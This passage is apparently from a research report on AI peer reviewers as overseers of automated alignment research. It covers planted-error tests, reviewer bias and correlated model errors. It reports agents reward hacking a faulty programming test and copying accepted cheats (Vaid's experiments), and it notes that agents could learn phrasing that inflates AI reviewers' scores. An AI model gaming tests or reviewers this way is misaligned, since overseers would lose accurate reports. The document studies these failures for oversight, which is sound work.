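Models might also score a paper higher because its authors call it new. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) searched the abstracts of 99,245 journal articles submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" and "for the first". They found that 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. ChatGPT gave these articles higher average quality scores than the rest in all four broad areas of research, by between 0.08 and 0.11 points on a four-point scale. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality but only 0.002 for rigour.

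This doesn't show that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers whose work is more original have more reason to call it original, and longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and also tend to score higher. Kousha and Thelwall had no expert scores for individual articles, only averages for university departments, so they couldn't check whether the higher scores were deserved.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They had AI models rewrite 120 conference papers to sound more confident or more cautious about their novelty, while preserving the methods and results. On a ten-point scale, confident wording raised the overall scores from model reviewers by 0.19 points on average, and cautious wording lowered them by 0.35. The effects varied between reviewers, and some scores fell even when the wording was more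 confident. The changes are small, but an agent that can rewrite and resubmit with little effort could learn which phrases raise a particular reviewer's scores. Removing claims of novelty from the text before assessing it would be a simple precaution.

Chen and colleagues tried using a model's judgement to steer the research. In two extra runs, for sycophancy and power seeking, the agents could test a method only if Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The surprise score measures how unlikely a researcher would be to think of the method, given the literature. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

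Their scores on the benchmarks were as good as or better than before. In simulated adversarial conversations, the more novel method made the model much safer on power seeking, but on sycophancy it did worse than the ordinary method and only slightly better than no training. Some of this could be chance, since there was only one run per fault, but the results give no reason to treat novelty as a sign of safety.

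The novelty scores may be inflated. Agents could resubmit a rejected proposal as often as they liked, so some proposals may have passed because of a lucky rating or a better description. An independent search for earlier work on the two winning methods would show whether they were as new as the judge rated them.

### When the earlier work is unpublished

Even a perfect literature search can't find unpublished work. Suppose a university biology team describes an unpublished finding to a chatbot while asking for help with its data. Some months later, the chatbot's maker announces that its research agents have discovered the same thing.

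The biologists might object that they had already made the finding, and suspect that the agents had seen their work or had more human guidance than the company admits. The company might reply that it doesn't train its models on users' conversations and that its researchers can't read those conversations.

Both sides could be right about the facts. The biologists may have made the discovery first, and the agents may still have made it independently. It could also have been new to the published literature when the company announced it. The biologists' dated notes and data could help settle who was first. Whether the agents worked independently depends on what instructions and information they received and how much people steered them.

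The same problem could easily arise in alignment research, where people discuss unfinished ideas with the same models that run the experiments. To resolve such a dispute, developers would need to keep the agents' full instructions, the documents they could read and a dated log of each human intervention, as well as a record of the literature search. Outside researchers who share unpublished ideas with a model would be wise to keep their own dated records.

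## How many errors do model reviewers find?

Language models can also check research for mistakes, and they can read far more papers than people can. To measure how many they find, researchers plant errors in papers, as they have done with human reviewers. In three tests from 2026, the best systems found between 71% and 81% of the planted errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found 29% of major errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a direct comparison.

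### How a planted-error test works

The tester takes a real paper and changes a small part to introduce an error. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the original paper says the authors trained and tested their model on separate data, and the altered version says they used the same data for both. The reviewer comments on the altered paper, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether any comment identifies the planted error. To count false alarms, the tester also runs the reviewer on an unaltered copy and checks whether the reviewer's complaints are justified.

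Judges can err in deciding whether a reviewer found a planted error and whether a comment is a false alarm. A comment such as "the evaluation needs more detail" may come close to the planted error without identifying it, so a lenient judge will inflate the detection rate. False alarms are harder to count because a copy with no planted errors may still contain real mistakes, and a reviewer who finds one deserves credit. Many studies measure only detection, not false alarms.

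Early tests were tiny. In one by Liu and Shah, models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

### Thirty papers and twelve reviewers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that also counted false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors of four types in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all recent. Citation errors misreport what another paper found, numerical errors affect numbers, mathematical errors affect equations, and general errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, while a blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140.

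Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, and nearly all the altered copies contained one error of each type. Language models wrote the errors, and three models from different companies voted on whether each review had identified them. One of the researchers judged the reviews of one paper without seeing the votes and agreed with the models on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the models counted an error as found and the researcher did not, so the reported detection rates may be slightly too high.

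The twelve reviewers included Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working from a single request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Opus 4.7 and could also use tools. Zubeldia and colleagues had built another system, Skepthical, from models by all three companies. They froze it the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they could not have tuned it to those papers. Three systems led in both fields:

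| Errors found (%) | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Astrophysics** | | | | | |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| **Machine learning** | | | | | |
| Skepthical | 53.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
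| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 57.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 60.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Skepthical's lead in astrophysics was statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning was not. The weakest reviewers, two small models trained to review papers, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

Reviewers usually found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, but for general errors the detection rate didn't rise steadily from subtle to blatant. In the machine-learning papers, the nine more capable systems found an average of 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors were typos and similar slips, while the clear ones included references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. An agent that invents evidence does far more harm than one that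 misspells a word, so a total that counts both errors equally can be misleading.

### What instructions, retrieval and code added

Zubeldia and colleagues first asked each model, in a single sentence, to write a referee report. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 64% of the errors, Opus 4.7 found 44% and Gemini found 11%. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how, the figures rose to 81%, 72% and 51%. A 471-word prompt that listed the four kinds of error and gave brief examples achieved most of this gain, with figures of 76%, 66% and 49%.

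A model asked only for a review may also leave out errors it noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) gave 115 papers, each with one planted error, to systems that write ordinary reviews. The best system listed 27% of the planted errors as weaknesses. Some of the others appeared in its working notes but not in its final review.

Retrieval helped find citation errors in astrophysics papers. Skepthical has to download cited papers and compare them with how the reviewed paper describes them. It found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too, but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical did no better than GPT-5.5, which had only the reviewed paper. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned that literature well enough to detect many false claims without retrieval. Retrieval should therefore matter most for work that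 a model hasn't learned, including anything published after its training.

Even with mandatory retrieval, Skepthical missed errors because it checks at most 13 claims per paper. Its citation checker found only 11 of the 21 citation errors that the system found in astrophysics. The checker usually missed an error because it had never selected the claim for checking.

Running code helped find errors that a short program can test. Claude Code running Opus 4.7 found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, while the same model with the same instructions but no tools found 79%. For mathematical errors, the figures were 71% and 55%. Running code gave no clear gain in machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and numbers to check. When given the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no programs for the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the model without tools.

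### How many complaints were false?

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of complaints about clean copies that are clearly false, not the share of sound papers that receive a false complaint. Most systems had a rate below 10%. Skepthical made about seven complaints per clean paper, of which 2.8% were false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

Two models compared citation complaints with the cited papers, Python code tested numerical complaints, and three models voted on general complaints. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints. This may have favoured Skepthical, since the module would tend to accept complaints it had produced.

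These judgements were shakier than the ones about detection. The correlation between any two of the three models' votes was between 0.32 and 0.58 for general complaints, compared with at least 0.9 for detections. No person checked a sample. Complaints that the judges called ambiguous didn't count as false, although a human overseer would still have to deal with them. Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Across the more capable systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

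Counting false alarms can change which reviewer looks best. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors with the short (471-word) prompt and 61% with the long one. But 17% of its complaints were false with the short prompt, compared with 3% with the long one. Skepthical found only slightly more errors than GPT-5.5 did with the short prompt, so its main advantage over that set-up was fewer false alarms.

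### Errors of omission

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial service Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

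The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed the details of a study's preregistration (a public plan made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

An inserted mistake often contradicts something elsewhere in the paper, but a deletion may leave the text consistent, so the reviewer has to know what ought to be there. A paper would have the same kind of gap if it reported an AAR's best score without saying how many methods the agent had tried. A checklist of required statements might help, as one did for junior reviewers of clinical trials.

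Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and someone would have to sort through them to find the roughly seven that identified planted errors. Litvak also only spot-checked the errors and the model's scoring.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar totals across a wider range of subjects. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, they planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. Their best system, also running GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. The best system found 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small mathematical changes, such as a reversed sign. GPT-5.5 did much better at mathematics in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, perhaps because Nguyen and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning.

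Nguyen and colleagues also offered a version of the system to the public. Users voted on only 2.5% of its comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model classified 39% of the disliked comments as false positives and another 22% as correct points that the author had apparently dismissed, so a dislike doesn't always mean that the reviewer was wrong.

### Judging an experiment before anyone runs it

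An overseer may also have to judge an experiment before there are any results. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgment with 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes a real experiment from a highly rated machine-learning paper. The other is the same proposal with an edit that undermines the experiment, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival or changing a second factor at the same time as the one under study. The edit typically affects about 2% of the text. The experiments come from machine learning in general, but alignment researchers also need to judge whether a planned experiment could support its conclusion, and Ebadian and colleagues designed the test with automated alignment research in mind.

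The model compares each pair twice, in opposite orders, and chooses the sounder proposal each time. It gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about 8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

Even a perfect judge might not score 100%. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning examine a sample, and estimated that 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw. If a perfect judge chose the original in half of the remaining pairs, it would score 93%, about 15 points above Opus 5. In most of the pairs that the human reviewers did not accept, they agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not think the change clearly made the experiment worse. Some of these judgements are evidently unclear even to people. The study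 did not measure how well people do on the models' task.

Comparing two proposals is also easier than judging one alone, which is what an overseer usually has to do. In a further test, models scored each proposal in 1,000 of the pairs separately, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher score in 68.8% of the pairs (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50%. Ebadian and colleagues had left out pairs that some models found easy, so this figure doesn't measure how often Opus 5 would recognise flawed experiments in general. Still, it suggests that a high score from a model is weak evidence that an experiment is sound.

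When models chose the flawed proposal, they had often noticed the issue and excused it. Some accepted a flaw because it was common practice in the field. One preferred a proposal that leaked information to the model being trained, because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others repeated the flawed proposal's justification as if it were evidence. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer of AI-generated research, because an agent can easily supply a plausible reason for every choice. Telling the models that one proposal contained a flaw, and what kind of flaw to look for, made them considerably more accurate.

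Scores on these tests become outdated quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43% on *Tampered ML*, while Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Litvak ran Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in June, and Zubeldia and colleagues used models of about the same age. Developers have released stronger models since, so none of these figures is an upper limit on what AI reviewers can do now.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

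A detection rate for planted errors is useful only if reviewers find real errors about as often. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on both in *Beyond Imitation*. They used a model to insert contradictions into conference papers, and their system found more than 70% of those that contradicted a paper's main claims. In papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of errors, it identified the stated error 16% of the time, or 26% when the judge also accepted a similar criticism.

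One likely reason is that the planted errors were easier to spot. People who examined 50 of the contradictions found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. But the withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas Teo and colleagues designed their system for machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal notices were so vague that the judge could hardly match a criticism to them. The system also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The result is a good reason to distrust planted-error scores, but it can't show how much they overstate detection.

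Newer systems have done much better on one kind of real error. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested such systems on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors in proofs or equations that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%).

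Google's researchers were testing their own product, and they did not count false alarms on these papers. The tool's final stage uses web search, so it might have found a retraction notice, which Teo and colleagues ruled out in their test by switching off web search. When Google offered an earlier version to authors at two conferences, 56% of those who responded at one and 65% at the other described its feedback as mostly or entirely factual. The 90% is still strong evidence that models can find real errors in proofs, but the result may not carry over to experiments.

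Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for errors that nobody had yet reported. Their checker, which ran on GPT-5, read 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers and reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. The researchers examined 316 of these reports and confirmed 263 (83%), including 86 that could affect a result or mislead a reader. In one paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The false alarms often came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text.

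This approach measures how many of a checker's reports are right, but not how many real errors it misses. To estimate that, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If 83% of its 4.7 reports per paper are correct, it finds 3.9 real errors per paper. If it also finds 60% of real errors, the average paper contains 6.5, and the checker misses 2.6 of them. If it finds only 30%, the average paper contains 13, and it misses about nine.

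Real errors could well be harder to find than planted ones. A planted error changes one passage and leaves the rest of the paper intact, so a reviewer can often catch it by comparing two passages. An author who makes an honest mistake usually believes it, so a miscalculated number may appear in the abstract, the tables and the conclusion. If a bug in an AAR's code let test questions into the training data without the agent noticing, its paper might contain no contradiction.

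## Do model reviewers repeat human failures and each other's?

If one model misses an error, another model or a person may still catch it, but only if their blind spots differ. Those blind spots may overlap, because models learn from human writing and from much of the same text as one another. In the most detailed comparison of model and human reviews, scientists rated both, one criticism at a time.

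### Forty-five scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose human reviews and original manuscripts were public. Three AI agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could read the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, but not open the publisher's site. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

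The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging reviews of papers in their own subfields, deciding whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
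| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. Of the three models' leads over the best human in the last column, only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant.

That lead depends heavily on judgements of importance, which are unreliable. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its importance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for its correctness. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. The models may have benefited too from being limited to five criticisms, which gave them a reason to leave out minor points. The human reviewers made nearly nine each. But when Kim and colleagues later let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, the quality of its criticisms didn't fall, though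 another model judged the quality in that test.

About 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper (margin of error 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the models' other criticisms, but judged a somewhat smaller share important.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a CERN particle-physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps such material in-house and nobody expects authors to publish it. Models can also accept common practices too readily, as some did in the *Tampered ML* test.

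The next most common weaknesses were demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, and complaints that the paper lacked something it actually contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation for correcting it. Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on agents losing track of what they have read in long papers with many files. The scientists also found that the three models' reviews repeated one another and were sometimes vague or long-winded.

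The models' main strengths were checking statistics and reading code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and said they rarely do this themselves because it takes too long. This is encouraging for overseeing automated alignment researchers, whose papers normally come with code.

### Why models overlap but pooling still helps

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A pair matched if both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Among reviews by different models, 21% of pairs matched, compared with 3% among reviews by different people.

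These percentages are shares of pairs, so they depend on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If they make the same nine, only 9 of 81 match, or 11%. The models wrote shorter lists, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Whole panels are easier to compare. On a panel of three people, 45% of the criticisms were raised by only one member, compared with 24% on a panel of three models.

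Panels of three people raised 3.9 useful criticisms per paper that only one reviewer made. Replacing one person with a model left that number unchanged, and replacing all three cut it to 1.8. But three models also made only half as many criticisms in total as three people, partly because each model was limited to five. Useful criticisms made by only one reviewer were 14% of the models' total and 15% of the people's. An all-model panel clearly gave authors less variety, but the study can't show how much of that difference would remain without the limit.

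This overlap and the planted-error results, in which several systems together found many more errors than the best one alone, can both hold because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured which few criticisms a reviewer chooses to raise, while a planted-error test measures whether at least one system mentions a known error anywhere in its review. Suppose a paper has ten flaws and two models each notice eight of them, six of which are the same. Together they cover all ten if they list everything they notice, but only four if each may list just four and both rank the same four as most serious.

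Even when a pool of models contains the right answer, it may not be obvious which model has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was correct only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Pooling is therefore most useful when someone can confirm each reported error, for instance by running the code, and much less useful when the models simply vote.

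### Biases learned from people

Human reviewers sometimes favour authors from famous institutions, and a model trained on human writing could learn to do the same. The evidence that models do this is mixed. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) varied the author details on papers and found that models strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. Several models also showed smaller gender effects. Some of these biases were clearer in the probabilities a model gave to each possible score than in the score it reported, so training may have hidden a preference without removing it.

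*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found no such effect. One of its two models gave papers an average of 7.43 out of 10 with no authors named, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, obscure ones. Affiliation also didn't affect how many planted errors the models found. However, both were open models that gave nearly every paper a similar score, so any favouritism would have been hard to detect. Their averages for different groups of papers ranged only from 7.0 to 8.1, while human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances.

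Newer models aren't all so generous. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review the same 504 conference papers, half of them accepted. The average score was about 3.6 out of 10 from GPT-5.5, 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8 from the open model Qwen3 VL. A 6 is well above GPT-5.5's average but well below Qwen3 VL's, so averaging raw scores from different models makes little sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would rank an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

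*Style over Substance?* found that some model reviewers tended to prefer confident writing even when the science was the same, much as some respond to claims of novelty. The effect was strong in some models and slight in others, and whether the English seemed native or non-native made little difference. Some evidence suggests that writing style sways human reviewers too, so the models may have learned this preference from people, but none of these studies traced a preference back to the training data. An overseer can easily hide the authors' names from a reviewer, but style is harder to remove because every paper has to be written in some style.

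### Errors that models share

Models can also share mistakes with each other, whether or not people make them too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

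Choosing models from different companies didn't help. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by how weaker models did on the same questions. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise just because strong models fail only on the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

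Judging what an experiment implies about a future AI system is quite unlike picking the better of two chatbot answers. Forecasting is perhaps a little closer, since it also requires judgement under uncertainty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were old. Some may also have seen a few of the answers in training, but excluding the suspect questions made no real difference.

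### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

A simple formula converts correlated reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose each reviewer's score contains an error with variance v, and the errors of any two reviewers have the same correlation, ρ. If n reviewers score a paper, the error in their average score has this variance:

variance = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

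With independent reviewers, ρ is zero and the variance is v / n. The bracket is the penalty for shared errors, and it grows with the panel because each reviewer's error is correlated with those of the n − 1 others. A panel of m independent reviewers would have a variance of v / m, so setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten reviewers with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. However many reviewers join the panel, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which in this case is 2:

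| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

ρ should measure the correlation between reviewers' errors, not between their scores. Two good reviewers will often give similar scores because both can recognise a good paper, and that agreement is harmless. Estimating ρ therefore requires some cases where the right answer is known.

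By this formula, the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten weaker judges (five open models, each with two different prompts) had an error correlation of 0.21 and was worth 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, while the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

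An overseer who ignores these correlations will be too confident. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote from the panel of ten as separate evidence, one set of answers often looked significantly better than another. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was no longer significant once they counted each question only once.

The formula applies to averaged scores and assumes that every pair of reviewers is equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that it describes raw errors directly only if all the reviewers' errors have the same variance. The formula measures independence, not accuracy, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones. This panel was worth 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, but its majority vote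 was right less often (91.5% vs. 93.3%). On a safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did slightly better than the three-model panel (71.3% vs. 68.0%). Adding different but weaker reviewers can therefore help or hurt, and only a test on cases with known answers can show which.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A model reviewer might also prefer text that resembles its own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. We can't tell from those figures alone whether the reviewers favoured model-written text or the model-written papers were better.

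Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, tested whether reviews written with a language model's help favour papers written the same way. They studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using typical AI vocabulary to identify the assisted ones. Compared with unassisted reviews, assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Leniency towards weak papers could explain the larger difference, because assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of every kind and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. When Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, the differences were 0.24 points for ordinary papers and 0.34 for AI-assisted ones, and the gap between those two figures could be chance.

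They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews without human help. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Among accepted papers, it did not score AI-assisted ones higher. Reviewers who used a model as an assistant separated good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did alone, so they evidently didn't just copy its scores.

The vocabulary test can't identify which model helped with a given paper, so the study tested for a preference for AI-assisted writing in general. A model could still prefer its own writing. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier experiments, on tasks other than peer review, in which models rated their own text more highly. For research papers, the evidence of self-preference is weaker than the evidence of shared errors.

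A model that didn't notice a mistake while writing a paper may well overlook it again while reviewing. This is a better reason than favouritism not to let one model do both. Rewriting the paper in another style might remove the favouritism, but the mistake would still be there. The same concern applies to the monitor in Chen and colleagues' study, which ran on the same model as the agents.

### When agents see each other's work

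The shared errors described so far came from models working separately, but agents that communicate can also pass errors to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were forbidden to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test.

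When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but they can also learn a method that passes the test from a visible cheat, even if the reviewer has rejected it.

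Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that kept cheating in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But in smaller teams where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

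Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The results are still relevant to automated alignment research because the agents in Wen and colleagues' study shared their findings and code in much the same way.

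If five agents with a shared log all report that a method works, their agreement may be little more evidence than one report. Comparing their programs might not expose the common source, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code. The same danger applies to reviewers who read each other's reports before writing their own, as the NIH panels' discussions suggest. An overseer who wants independent opinions should collect all the reviews before sharing any. Using new agents may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

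## Which claims can be settled by rerunning or proof?

Reviewers' opinions matter less when someone can test a claim directly. They can rerun an experiment or have a program verify every step of a proof, and the result won't depend on how convincing the paper is. But each check settles only a narrow question, so a paper can pass several and still be wrong.

Take the agent's training method for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B, which scored 82% on MASK. Five checks could apply to a paper like this one. The errors in the last column are invented:

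| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code with the paper | The paper describes what the code does | The 82% came from an earlier version of the code |
| Run the same code again | The code produces the reported score | Test questions leaked into the training data and inflate the score every time |
| Write new code from the paper | The result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code | The model has learned to dodge questions, and the test counts that as honesty |
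| Try new data and models | The result isn't peculiar to one dataset or model | The new tests don't measure deception well either |
| Check a formal proof | The theorem follows from its definitions | The theorem defines honesty in a way that nobody intended |

### Does the code match the paper?

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well language models find mismatches between papers and their code. It uses 92 real mismatches, collected from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 more that GPT-5 created by altering code. Each mismatch had to change the method meaningfully. In one real case, the paper described adjusting a network's layers with two learned quantities, but the code first squeezed both into the range from 0 to 1.

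The best of the 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7% of the real mismatches. When the researchers checked the mismatches reported in 20 papers, 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 88% of GPT-5's were correct. But these two models found only 41% and 51%, respectively, of the 129 known mismatches in those papers, which may contain others that nobody has found. A reported mismatch is therefore worth investigating, but when a model reports no mismatches, the paper may well still contain some.

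The models had most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. A checker can look in the code for each step the paper describes. Finding an important omission is harder, because any program contains hundreds of details that no paper would mention, and the checker has to recognise the one that matters. In the deception study, that could be a line that trains the model from several random starts and keeps the best.

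The models also did worse on long programs, and most did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. This suggests they may also struggle to check AARs' papers, which are always new. However, the models could only read the code, not run it. The test included no Claude model, so it doesn't measure the monitor that Chen and colleagues used. The test also left out ordinary bugs, which a comparison with the paper may never reveal.

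### Running the same code again

AI agents have become very good at rerunning code that works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which an agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent running GPT-4.1 scored 33%. On a corrected version of the test in 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and several others scored 97%.

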